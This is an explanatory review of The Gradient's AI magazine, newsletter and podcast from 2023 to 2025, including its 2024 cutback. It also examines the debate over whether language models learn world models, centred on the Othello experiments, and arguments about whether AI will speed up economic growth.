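# The Gradient after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2025: its essays, newsletter and podcast

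## How The Gradient ran its magazine, newsletter and podcast, and why it cut back

The Gradient is an online magazine about artificial intelligence that volunteers run alongside their studies and jobs. Students and researchers at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory founded it in 2017, and its first articles came out in May 2018. The editors added a podcast and a newsletter called the Update in 2021. They later set up Sigmoid Social, a server on Mastodon, which is a social network of many independent sites.

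OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Much of what The Gradient published from 2023 to 2025 concerns three disputes: whether the systems behind such chatbots form some inner model of the world, whether AI will speed up economic growth, and what "alignment" should aim at.

Alignment means making an AI system act as people intend, though people disagree about whose intentions count. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do the full range of tasks people can, though definitions differ on whether physical tasks count.

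### The people and the money

The Gradient's founders wrote in *A Note from the Editors* that few people outside the field understood AI beyond a superficial level, that the research was in dense papers, and that popular reporting kept falling back on science fiction. They wanted "to ground the discussion in technical facts" by publishing accessible but technically informed overviews of research areas, and critical essays by researchers or experts. Years later, the magazine still asked for these two kinds of article in its guidelines for writers.

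According to those guidelines, The Gradient wanted authors who did not already have a popular blog or a large following. It gave them an editor and set no deadlines. Authors kept sole ownership and could change or delete a piece even after publication. Each essay is therefore its author's position, which the editors helped to put clearly, and the collection has no house line. The readership was respectable for a student project, with 1.5 million page views in the first three years and an average of about 50,000 for the ten most popular articles.

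Nearly everyone on the editorial board also had a job or was a student. Cofounder Hugh Zhang was a graduate student at Harvard, and cofounder Andrey Kurenkov was doing a PhD in robotics at Stanford and co-hosting a different AI podcast. Justin Landay was a data scientist at the online marketplace Etsy, and Jonathan Xue, who co-wrote the short version of the newsletter, was still in high school. Two of the three main products, the podcast and the newsletter, depended heavily on one volunteer, Daniel Bashir, an engineer working on machine learning compilers (software that turns AI models into instructions for chips). He hosted, recorded and produced the podcast and ran the newsletter.

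The Gradient never had much money. It is a registered non-profit in the United States, and it asked for donations to cover hosting so that it could avoid advertising and paywalls. From 2021 readers could also support it through Substack, which hosts its newsletter and podcast. Sidestack, a directory of newsletters, lists the price as $5 a month or $50 a year. Subscribers got early access to articles and a shorter extra newsletter, the Mini-Update, which was in effect the only thing behind a paywall.

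### The magazine

The Gradient published at least sixteen articles in 2023, ten in 2024 and one in 2025. Six of the 2024 articles came out between 24 February and 20 April, and then nothing appeared until August. The last that year was Henry Kvinge's piece of 16 November on the role of mathematics in machine learning.

The few pieces covered a wide range of subjects. At the technical end, Michael Bronstein, Taco Cohen and Petar Veličković introduced geometric deep learning, a way of designing neural networks around the symmetries of their data. Kola Ayonrinde explained Mamba, an alternative to the design that most language models use. Jack Morris asked whether text embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside a program, perfectly encode the text. Fatima Zahra El Hajji wrote about deep learning for single-cell sequencing, and Richard Dewey and Ciamac Moallemi wrote about language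 models in financial markets.

The magazine also ran essays on ethics. Zac Cogley's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* came out in January 2023, a week before Kenneth Li's article on whether language models learn world models. An article the next month was about whether artists whose work makes AI art possible should be paid for it, and Yennie Jun surveyed gender bias in AI in April 2024. A minority of the articles were long arguments that drew on both technical and philosophical material, such as those by Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang, by Jessica Dai, and by Joel Lehman and Amanda Ngo. These are also the ones that take positions clear enough to be tested against later events.

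The magazine published little about policy in the narrow sense. It sorted most of its articles by topic, and none of those listed for 2023 and 2024 is labelled "Policy". The last article with that label is Salla Westerstrand's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Demos*, from 26 September 2022. Labels are a crude measure, because an essay on paying artists is about policy even without the label, and Ramani and Wang's essay on growth has obvious uses for a government. But a reader who wanted to know what a particular law required would have needed the newsletter.

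### The Update and the Mini-Updates

The Gradient (2021) announced the Update as a weekly, but it soon settled into coming out about every two weeks. The Gradient sent issue #40 on 3 January 2023 and issue #83 on 11 September 2024, which is 43 issues in 617 days. The first forty issues came out at about the same rate.

Newsletter issues were substantial. The Gradient's *Update #71*, from March 2024, begins with an appeal for volunteer editors, followed by two long items, one on news and one on research. Each has a summary, an overview and a signed opinion under the heading "Our Take". Sixteen short summaries of other outlets' stories follow, then a few papers that Bashir liked and a request for donations.

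The news item was about Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, whose first patient had just used the implant to move a cursor and play chess on a live stream. Sharut Gupta, then a PhD student at MIT, pointed out that an implant had let a person control a cursor as early as 2004, though with wires through the skin. She also objected that Neuralink had not disclosed how many subjects the trial had or which outcomes it was measuring. Despite these criticisms, one reader accused the editors in the comments of playing to "Neuralink's PR orchestra", because the patient could already play chess before the operation. The reader had a fair point about the wording, but also claimed that the device only does what eye-tracking does. That does not fit Gupta's account, in which the electrodes sit in a region that controls the intention to move.

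For the research item, Landay explained a paper from UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind on hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with confidence. The researchers trained a small model further on trivia questions and found that it answered wrongly more than 60% of the time on subjects that were rare in its original training data. On unfamiliar questions, the model defaulted to a sort of average guess, which the researchers could change. In a multiple-choice test, they first spread the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions evenly over four letters, and the model later gave each letter a 25% probability on unfamiliar questions. When they made the correct answer to such training questions always B or C, the model split evenly between B and C. They could also add a fifth option meaning "unsure" and train the model to default to it.

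That does not scale well, because someone has to label the unfamiliar examples for every new task. For longer texts, the researchers therefore trained the model against a second model that scores answers and is designed to give lower scores to anything unfamiliar. On the most obscure subjects, the model trained this way produced between a fifth and a half as many false facts as models trained with the other methods.

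Landay's explanation is careful and would have saved a busy reader an hour. The opinion after it offers little beyond the points that hallucinations are a large problem and that it would be interesting to see whether the findings carry over to images and video. Gupta's opinion is sharper, but based on this issue, the Update was better at explaining than at judging.

The Mini-Updates were shorter, with one news story and one paper each. Xue and Ather Fawaz, a software engineer, wrote five of them between 26 June and 10 September 2024, about one every nineteen days instead of the promised two weeks. Mini-Update #45 showed signs of haste. It covered companies' trouble adopting AI and a new image model from Meta, but went out under the headline of #44, which was about a security breach at OpenAI.

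The newsletter regularly covered policy. Of the last seven full Updates, four in a row led with law or government: the record labels' suits against two AI music companies (#79), Kamala Harris's positions on AI regulation (#80), the start of enforcement of the EU's AI Act (#81) and the many lawsuits against the large AI companies (#82). Mini-Update #47 reported that the United Kingdom had signed "the first international AI safety treaty". This must be the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature that month, though "safety" is a loose term for a convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Some of the short items also covered policy. Issue #71 noted that at least fifteen US states had passed laws on deepfakes, and that the Federal Trade Commission was looking into Reddit's sale of its users' posts as training data.

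The final issue of The Gradient's newsletter, *Update #83*, covered how fraudsters use AI to collect streaming royalties. It also covered PlanSearch, a method in which a language model searches over high-level plans for a program before writing the code. Zhang, the magazine's cofounder, co-wrote the PlanSearch paper.

### The podcast

Bashir's interviews were long, and he prepared for them by reading. His October 2024 conversation with Jacob Andreas of MIT lasts almost two hours. Bashir took Andreas through his papers more or less in order, from two 2014 papers on how words relate to space and syntax, through one from 2019, to his recent work on language models as models of agents and of the world. The show notes include a timed outline and links to ten papers. The interview is more useful than most profiles for learning what a researcher thinks.

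At its busiest the podcast was weekly, with an episode on each of the twelve Thursdays from 25 January to 11 April 2024. Guests in those weeks included the historian of psychedelics Benjamin Breen, the journalist and magazine executive Nicholas Thompson and the theorist of computation Michael Sipser. Investors and science fiction authors had also been guests, according to The Gradient's *A Platform for Discussion and Learning about AI*.

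The guests also disagreed about what to worry about. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, talked about Safeguarded AI, a British government-funded programme that looks for mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely. The philosopher David Thorstad argued against longtermism, the view that what matters most about an action is its effect on the far future, which is a common reason for prioritising the risk of human extinction. Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind discussed how to define AGI usefully. By December 2024, the podcast was not always about AI. Philip Goff spent an hour on panpsychism, the theory that consciousness is a basic feature of matter, and the episode's outline has no item about AI.

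Bashir recorded a yearly review with Nathan Benaich, who runs the investment firm Air Street Capital and publishes an annual *State of AI Report*. They made four, the last in January 2026. The review of 2024 spent about sixteen minutes of its hour and three quarters on international politics and regulation. The notes on the 2025 review are more detailed, and sceptical of broad AI laws. Benaich and Bashir compared sector-specific regulators with a single policy for all AI, and noted that experiments by individual US states make the rules unpredictable. The notes say that the EU's AI Act, "born before GPT-4, takes effect in a world shaped by GPT ...". Only three member states were in compliance by late 2025.

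They also discussed open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. The idea was that controls have to target how such models spread, because nobody can recall the files. Among risks more generally, the outline ranks cybersecurity above existential risk (human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe).

The scepticism about broad laws deserves some discount, since Benaich's firm owns shares in AI companies that such laws would bind. Benaich did not hide this, and named several of them at the start of the episode. The pair also went back over their old predictions, and found that they had done well on politics and regulation and badly on mergers among chip makers. For 2026 they predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones at the frontier. (In early December 2026 the strongest public models were still American.)

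### The cutback of November 2024

On 21 November 2024 Zhang, Kurenkov and Bashir released a half-hour recording titled *Some Changes at The Gradient*. They attributed the changes to a lack of time, and Bashir wrote in the accompanying note that at least some of the team were "running on fumes". They mentioned money mostly to say that they had never had much. Substack brought in "a bit", which they spent on software, and they tried to pay themselves a little from it.

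The announcement came well after the slowdown. Subscribers had not received an Update for ten weeks or a podcast interview for six. The Gradient had also been short of editors for some time, having appealed for volunteers eight months earlier in Update #71.

The most explicit cut was to the magazine. The editors would no longer accept pitches for unwritten articles, though they would consider finished pieces. Bashir apologised to writers who had never received an answer, and admitted that the team had tried several ways of managing the queue without success. The change was significant because help with drafts was most of what The Gradient could offer authors who had no platform of their own. With no deadlines on either side, that work could also go on indefinitely. Afterwards the magazine published nothing for six and a half months, until Benjamin Spiegel's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* on 4 June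 2025. The next article, Peli Grietzer's long essay on virtue ethics and alignment, came out on 18 February 2026 and was still the newest in The Gradient's feed on 20 June.

The editors aimed to continue the newsletter "as before" and add a section with the best writing from the community. But Update #83, published before the announcement, was still the latest as of November 2025, and the new section had not appeared. The closest thing to it was an article about AI agents from another newsletter, *Exponential View*, which The Gradient sent to its subscribers two weeks after the announcement.

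Bashir meant to continue the podcast at a slower pace and eventually move it out of The Gradient, because its range had outgrown the magazine's. New episodes had come out about every eight days between September 2023 (episode 91) and 10 October 2024 (episode 140), but only four more appeared by the end of January 2026. The episode with Goff and the review of 2024 came out in December 2024. Eleven months later came an interview with Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, on aligning AI with human values, and the review of 2025 followed on 22 January 2026. In May 2026 that review was still the latest episode, and the podcast still appeared under The Gradient's name.

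The Sigmoid Social server was to stay online for as long as somebody paid for it. It was still running in the summer of 2025, when it had 597 active users. It was the most active part of the organisation, which published one article and one interview that year.

It is hard to find a cause beyond the one the editors gave. They did not report a quarrel or a loss of readers, and the notes to the recording suggest that some of their time had gone to other work. Zhang was publishing research on how to test language models, and Kurenkov had the other podcast. Their plans were optimistic, especially the one for the newsletter, and it would have been more accurate to tell subscribers that the Update had stopped.

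The same notes list the editors' five favourite articles. Three are from before ChatGPT. The other two are Ramani and Wang's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* and *The Artificiality of Alignment* by Dai, a former editor of the magazine. Bashir had forgotten to mention Dai's essay in the recording and added it to the list afterwards. In July 2026 The Gradient still had more than 62,000 subscribers on Substack.

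## Whether language models build a model of the world

Two writers in The Gradient disagree about whether language models build a model of the world. In *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (January 2023), Kenneth Li, a researcher at Harvard, used an experiment to argue that a network trained only to predict the next item in a sequence can form a world model. This is an internal representation of the process that produced the data, which the network uses to make its predictions. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (June 2025), Benjamin Spiegel, a PhD candidate at Brown University, argued that language models more likely learn an enormous number of shallow rules about which symbols follow which, and that Li's experiment is a poor guide to language.

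The difference matters in practice, because a system that relies on accidental correlations can fail on data unlike its training data.

### The Othello experiment

Li's essay explains an experiment that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had published three months earlier in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They used Othello, a board game that is simple but has far too many possible games to memorise. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player therefore has to know the colour of discs all over the board to work out which moves are legal.

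The researchers trained a small GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3, D3, C4, with no description of the board, the colours of the pieces or the rules.

Training reduced the share of the network's first-choice moves that were illegal from 93.29% to 0.01%. To check for memorisation, the researchers removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, and trained the network again. It still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time on games it had not seen.

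They then used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact from a network's internal activity, in this case whether a given square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. Even the untrained result is better than guessing, because random processing preserves some information about the moves.

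In the last step, the researchers picked one disc and adjusted the network's internal activity until the probe classified the disc as the other colour, while the list of moves stayed the same. The network's predictions changed to fit the new position. On average, the predicted set of legal moves was off by 0.12 squares, counting both missing moves and illegal ones, against 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors against 2.59.

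Editing gives stronger evidence than probing. A probe is trained on the correct answers, so a powerful one could work out the board from traces of the moves even if the network had never done so. The network might also contain a board that it doesn't use for its predictions. But if changing the board changes the predictions as the rules require, the network must be using something that works like a board. The unreachable positions are especially good evidence, because no game in the training data could have linked them to their legal moves.

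Li compares the network to a crow that sits outside a window, hears two people call out their moves, and starts calling out legal moves of its own. Probing the network is like finding a grid of seeds on the windowsill that matches the board. Editing the network is like rearranging the seeds and hearing the crow call a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Li does not claim that the crow understands the game, and concedes that researchers know at best a small fraction of the world model they would look for in a real language model.

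### Spiegel's objections

Spiegel's first objection is that Othello consists entirely of symbols. People can play a whole game with pen and paper, and the list of moves determines the board exactly. Physical tasks such as sweeping a floor can't be done on paper, and a description in words does not determine the full state of a room. A network's ability to recover a board from moves is therefore weak evidence that another network can recover the physical world from text.

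This is right about a complete model of the world, but a partial one would still be interesting. Text contains a lot of information about which things are inside which, who owns what and what happened first. Spiegel requires a "true world model" to predict the next state of the physical world from its history. By that standard, much of what people know about distant places from reading would not count as a world model either.

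The second objection is that fluent language may not require knowledge of the world. People can tell that "The fridge is in the apple" is absurd because they know how big fridges and apples are. Spiegel suggests that a language model could instead treat "the fridge" and "the apple" as separate grammatical categories, and learn a rule that allows the apple to be in the fridge but not the reverse. With enough text, it could learn such rules to cover every sensible sentence. Spiegel presents this as a conjecture, and also says training will usually find whatever is easier to learn than a world model.

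But a crude world model is sometimes easier to learn than a purely grammatical system. Ten thousand nouns form about 100 million ordered pairs, and a purely grammatical system would need to settle each pair separately. Storing a rough size for each noun takes only 10,000 entries and rules out a large share of the absurd pairs. So Spiegel's principle does not clearly favour his conclusion.

The essay's title refers to another argument about multimodal systems, which combine several kinds of data such as text, images and robot actions. Developers often train a separate component for each kind and then connect the components through a shared space of vectors (lists of numbers). Spiegel objects to pushing matching items towards the same vector, because one image can have many correct captions and many different movements can carry out the same instruction. Newer designs are less strict about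 this, but they still rely on a separate decoder for each kind of data to fill in the details, and the decoders may produce inconsistent results. Spiegel also argues that such systems learn ready-made concepts from human data, while general intelligence requires an ability to form new ones.

Spiegel would start with embodiment, in which a system learns by acting in an environment. The system would use the same perception for text, images and video, and the same action system for writing, handling objects and moving around. He accepts that this would be less efficient, and doubts that it would be commercially attractive while narrower systems sell. But AGI as he defines it must be able to repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food. He writes that the multimodal strategy is "sure to fail in the near term" to produce such a system.

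### Does the Othello network really have a board?

Li's evidence originally had a weakness. Simple linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Good results required a more powerful probe, which made it harder to rule out that the probe was computing the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025) recalled that this had left her unimpressed.

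Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that earlier linear probes did poorly because of the labels they used. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. This makes sense because the network predicts moves for both sides and the rules are the same for each. Linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", against about 75% with "black", "white" and "empty".

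Editing also became simpler, since adding a fixed vector to the network's activity was enough to flip a disc, with 0.10 errors on average against 2.72 without the edit. The researchers could also erase a disc, with 0.02 errors. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove these findings and failed. The simpler method improves on Li's because the probe is much less able to work out the board on its own.

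Spiegel's essay does not discuss the linear result. It relies on a later report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), produced in a training programme under Neel Nanda's supervision. The report concludes that the network probably works out the board from many narrow rules, each covering a small area. Spiegel gives the example of a rule that B4 is empty if it does not come before A4 in the list of moves.

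Discs in Othello change colour but never leave the board, so B4 is empty exactly when nobody has played there. The rule instead gives "empty" when B4 does not come before A4 in the list of moves. This is correct when A4 is the latest move, because every other move came before it. But if somebody plays B4 three moves later, B4 still does not come before A4, so the rule wrongly gives "empty". A simpler rule, that B4 is empty if it is not on the list, would be correct.

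The network has something close to the correct rule as well. Nanda and colleagues found that its first layer passes along information about which squares the players have used. Right after that step, a linear probe can distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* also describes a capture rule that sometimes misfires, and later layers then correct the result. The paper does not rule out that the network also has a single compact algorithm.

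These findings mostly concern how the network works out the board, and they do not show that it lacks a representation of one. A person can update the board after every move, but a network with eight layers cannot perform sixty updates in a row, so it needs shortcuts. Spiegel's argument is stronger for the second half of the game, when the network often settles on the legal moves before it has worked out the whole board. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a cruder method may be enough. But when Nanda and colleagues edited the network's representation of the board in late positions, its predictions still changed to match, with 0.112 errors.

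Mitchell points out that the rules would not transfer to a 10-by-10 board, and concludes that there is not yet strong evidence of abstract world models in language models. Her conclusion is reasonable if a world model has to be general and compact, but Li's definition requires only that the network represents the board and uses that representation.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random Othello games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, but the rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when they had to produce two moves in a row. Earlier training on language often made the results worse. Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' internal representations of the game and found similarities of 69% to 97% after aligning them mathematically.

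Yuan and Søgaard call this stronger evidence than the earlier studies, but it is weaker in an important way. Models can resemble one another without resembling the board, and the researchers did no editing. The comparison also used versions trained on only 20,000 games. Those versions made illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time on random games, so models can be very similar and still have a poor grasp of the rules. The study does show that models of more than one design can learn to make legal moves.

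### A good route from a bad map

Spiegel also cites *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), in which models predicted sequences well without learning the world behind them. The paper begins with the problem that legal moves can be too easy to predict. In a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, played until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without using any information about the board.

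They proposed two better tests. If two sequences lead to the same state, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If two sequences lead to different states, the model should be able to find continuations that are possible from only one of them. A score of 1 is perfect on either test.

In the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. A model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time, and a probe could identify the current intersection with 91% accuracy. But the model scored only 0.10 on the test with matching states. Replacing 1% of its turns with random legal ones reduced the share of valid journeys from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%.

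They also reconstructed the map implied by the routes of another model, which was trained on random journeys. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional errors in the routes do not fully explain these flaws, because adding errors to the correct routes at the same rate produced a much better map.

The same paper reports tests of the Othello networks, and the results complicate Spiegel's argument. The network behind Li's main results, which was trained on random games, scored 0.98 on matching states and at least 0.99 on different ones. It completed 97% of its games legally when the researchers replaced a tenth of its moves. A second network, which Li's team had trained on tournament games, scored 0.00 on matching states and completed only 5% of its games legally.

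One of the studies Spiegel cites against world models found a nearly perfect one in the network he criticises. The study also gives a better reason to doubt that the result extends to language. People write for a purpose, and in this respect ordinary text is more like tournament games or direct taxi routes than random moves. The gap between the Othello networks may be partly due to the amount of data, since there were only about 140,000 tournament games. In the taxi experiment, though, a larger model trained on ten times as many near-shortest routes did no better than the first.

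Vafa and colleagues tested full-size language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with a complete set of clues. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings open, it judged further statements consistently in only 21% of cases.

That result is weaker evidence against a world model than it seems, because a single disagreement over five statements counted as a failure. GPT-4 could have a perfectly coherent model of the seats and still get roughly the same score if it made an independent mistake in about one judgement in six. The models of late 2026 are also much more capable than GPT-4 and would probably do better on such small puzzles.

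### From board games to language

Jacob Andreas, whom Bashir interviewed about language and world models for the podcast episode *Jacob Andreas* (2024), takes a position between Li's and Spiegel's. Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that language models do model purposeful communication, but only "in a specific, narrow sense". From a piece of text, a model can infer something about the likely writer and use this to predict what comes next, even though training never gives it direct evidence of what any writer was thinking.

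In the abstract of a later talk, *Language Models as World Models?* (2025), Andreas also treats some of the questions as matters of definition but the most important ones as empirical. This is a sensible division, since Li and Mitchell agree about most of the Othello findings and disagree partly about how general something has to be before it counts as a world model.

There is some evidence from language itself. In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Andreas trained two language models further on simple artificial stories and instructions, and found at least weak traces in the models of the situations described. In the recorded lecture *Language Models as World Models* (2024), Andreas gave an example of what a model would have to keep track of. Janet wants to buy Jack a toy top, and Penny objects that he already has one. To continue the story sensibly, a reader needs to remember who owns what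 and know that people do not usually want the same present twice.

Two essays in The Gradient from July 2023 are about how to test for such knowledge. Terra Blevins argued that what a language model appears to know about grammar depends on how researchers ask. She favoured showing the model a few labelled sentences and having it label new ones. Arbitrary labels help show whether the model is using more than memorised terms. Naomi Saphra argued that researchers should study how a structure develops during training, because a feature of the finished network may be left over from earlier in training and no longer have a use.

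### Spiegel's forecast

Spiegel's forecast is about physical tasks, and Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang also treat robotics as a bottleneck in their essay on growth. The forecast concerns a single system that can repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food, so a robot that does one job well on a production line would not refute it. A fair test would have to cover many unrelated jobs in unfamiliar places.

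A general-purpose language model that could control a robot's body would challenge Spiegel's view more directly, because a system with only a model of syntax would probably do this badly. Such a trial would still be only indirect evidence about world models, because counting the robot's successes does not show what is inside the language model.

### The experiment that would settle it

There is no good version of Li's edit on a large language model trained on ordinary text. Li and colleagues suggested working up to this through models whose training data includes some game transcripts, and through artificial worlds described in natural language. Researchers were still using Othello for controlled studies in February 2026, when *MetaOthello* covered the case of several world models in one network.

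A suitable test might use stories about a kitchen in which people keep moving things between containers. Researchers would find where the model represents that the cup is in the cupboard, change only that, and then ask a range of questions, such as where to look for the cup, what will get wet if the sink overflows, and which doors someone has to open to lay the table. If the model has a usable picture of the kitchen, all the answers should change together, even for arrangements nobody is likely to have written about. If Spiegel is right, the edit should affect sentences similar to the original one but few others. The researchers should also tell different stories that end with the kitchen in the same state and check that the answers match, repeating the test enough times to tell a faulty model from an occasional slip.

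Testing the claim about embodiment would require a separate comparison. One system would combine components trained separately on text, images and actions, and the other would learn through a body from the start, using the same amount of computation. Both would then try to tie knots, cook meals and make car repairs that they had not practised. If the combined system did as well as the embodied one, Spiegel would be wrong about how to build AGI, even if he were right about what language models learn from text.

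## Whether AI will speed up economic growth

The physical skills that Spiegel found missing from AI, such as repairing a car, also matter for economic growth. In *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (June 2023), Arjun Ramani, a journalist at *The Economist*, and Zhengdong Wang, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, argued that AI is more likely to resemble the steam engine or the internet than to set off an unprecedented boom. They reasoned that the economy needs many things that language models cannot provide, and that these limit how much the rest of the economy can grow.

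"Transformative AI" often means a system that matches people at every economically valuable task. Ramani and Wang instead judge AI by its observed effect on the economy, above all whether growth rises well above the historical rate. Trend growth in output per person in the most advanced economy has never exceeded 3% a year, even with steam, electricity and computers. They do not rule out faster growth, but would want strong evidence before expecting it.

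### How a hundredfold improvement can merely double the economy

The argument starts from the economist William Baumol, who pointed out in the 1960s that the weakest sector can limit the growth of a whole economy. A sector is a bottleneck if it is both essential and hard to improve. Ramani and Wang imagine an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but does nothing for construction, that economy may only double.

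They give no calculation, but the figure is almost exactly right if people want equal amounts of the two products and workers can change jobs freely. Suppose the whole workforce could produce either one unit of writing or one unit of building a year. At first, half the workers do each job, producing 0.5 units of each product. Once writing is 100 times faster, a share w of the workforce produces 100w units of writing and the rest produce 1 − w units of building. The two amounts are equal when w is 1/101, so output is 100/101 units of each, or about 0.99, which is 1.98 times the original amount.

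Almost all of the gain comes from writers moving into construction. Even if writing were instant, output could not exceed one unit of each, because people would still have to construct the buildings. If construction also became 100 times faster, the whole economy would grow a hundredfold. Doubling the speed of construction instead would raise the total gain from 1.98 times to 3.92 times, about the same proportional increase as the hundredfold speedup in writing produced. If a think-piece were a perfect substitute for a building, everyone would write, and total output would go from 1 unit to 100. Real economies are somewhere in between, and Ramani and Wang concede in a footnote that the exact numbers depend on demand.

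The example leaves out how long the doubling would take. If it took ten years, the economy would grow by about 7% a year, more than twice the historical maximum of 3%. To keep growth within that maximum, the doubling would have to take about 23 years. So an economy with a severe bottleneck could still have a decade or two of growth that looks transformative by the essay's definition. The argument is much stronger against growth that keeps accelerating, because further cuts in the cost of writing add very little once that cost is close to zero.

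Ramani and Wang apply the same reasoning to invention. If research consists of summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes, and AI automates only the summarising, people still have to do the pipetting before anyone can write the next paper. They quote the economist Matt Clancy, who compares invention to a class project in which the teacher lets nobody leave until everyone has finished.

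### The technical and social hurdles

The essay's first technical bottleneck is robotics. Machines still could not tie shoelaces, and housing, healthcare, manufacturing and transport all involve a lot of physical work. Further increases in computing power also looked too expensive, and according to one forecast, high-quality text would run out by 2026.

Much human knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people have not written it down, or can't. Somebody with an excellent recipe but no cooking experience will probably not make a great dish. Ramani and Wang repeatedly found in their own jobs that experts could easily answer questions that no book or website covered. An AI might have to learn such things by doing the work, and few people would let it practise by running a multinational company or teaching a child to swim.

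Even AI that works may spread slowly. Train drivers on the London Underground earn close to twice the national median, although technology that could at least partly replace them has existed for decades. Regulation and complicated physical processes hold back housing, energy, transport and healthcare, which together make up over a third of US GDP. AI can also create work. Someone who opposes a building project can have GPT-4 write a 1,000-page objection in five minutes, which an official then has to answer. People may also value some things because a person made them, and that human work would stay expensive however good the machines became.

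Ramani and Wang call clearing all the hurdles "a combinatorially harder problem" than clearing some of them. Whether they are right depends on how independent the hurdles are. With ten independent hurdles and an 80% chance of clearing each, the chance of clearing all ten is 11%. If a single advance with an 80% chance of success would clear them all, the chance is still 80%. Robotics and tacit knowledge could well be related, since a machine that learned from experience as efficiently as people do would make progress on both.

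### Whether AI could clear the hurdles itself

The usual reply to Ramani and Wang was that AI could soon automate AI research and produce much more capable systems, which would then solve the other problems. Ramani and Wang refer readers to an exchange between Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, and the economist Ben Jones as "probably the best countercase" to their own arguments.

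*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) assessed the chance that gross world product would grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. Growth sped up over the last 10,000 years as a larger economy supported more people, who had more ideas. That loop weakened when people in richer countries began having fewer children. AI could restore it, because an economy can use its output to make more AI workers. According to Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, Open Philanthropy recruited Jones to review the report, and he found 30% growth implausible.

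Jones's best example is farming. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with one combine harvester, yet farming has shrunk from about half of the economy to a couple of percent. When something becomes cheap, people spend their money on whatever is still expensive. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%.

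Davidson got a fourfold increase from the same assumption. In the standard formula, output is (½a^ρ + ½b^ρ)^(1/ρ), where a and b are the amounts of the two kinds of work and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. Davidson used ρ = −½. As a becomes infinite, its term disappears and leaves (½)^(−2), or 4. If workers could also move out of the automated half, as in the example with writing and building, the same formula would give an eightfold increase. Jones's figure requires tasks that are considerably harder to substitute for one another, so much of this disagreement is about the value of ρ.

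A fourfold gain would allow a little over five years of 30% growth. Davidson thought AI could use that time to move into other things people want, for instance by designing robots or extending lives. He also expected competition to weaken political resistance, since a region that allowed automation would become much richer and others would copy it. Jones doubted that doctors, lawyers and public employees would accept automation so easily. He added that experiments take time, and that an AI with a new theory of physics might need a bigger particle collider to test it.

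Automating AI research avoids some of these delays. In an interview with Pethokoukis, *Acceleration though AI-automated R&D*, Davidson stressed that it requires no new chips or factories: "you don't have to do anything at all in the physical world". This is a good answer to the pipette example, at least for research done on computers.

Ramani and Wang replied in the essay that many of their hurdles also apply to AI research, so we may have to solve everything else before we can build an AI to do it for us. This goes too far, because an automated AI researcher would not need to build houses or teach swimming. They argue more convincingly that highly intelligent machines would not be enough to automate all research, let alone the whole economy. Even a brilliant design for a drug or a power station still needs trials, permits and construction.

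### Objections on the Effective Altruism Forum

David Mathers shared the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people expect AI to change the world soon. He called it an *Interesting shallow round-up of reasons to be skeptical* (2023) about transformative AI. Ramani and Wang replied good-humouredly that this was a better title than theirs.

One commenter accused them of moving from the modest claim that these hurdles might exist to the much stronger claim that AI must clear every one. They answered that any real hurdle could hold back growth on its own. But this is true only of essential hurdles, and they admit in the essay that AI may not need to solve "some or even all" of the technical problems it lists.

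The commenter also pointed out that developers were already replacing human feedback in training with feedback from AI. Ramani and Wang replied that the important step is from one human to none, not from many to one. That is consistent with their theory, but going from many to one also matters a great deal, because if one person could supervise the work that once took a thousand, the supply of supervisors would not limit anything for a long time.

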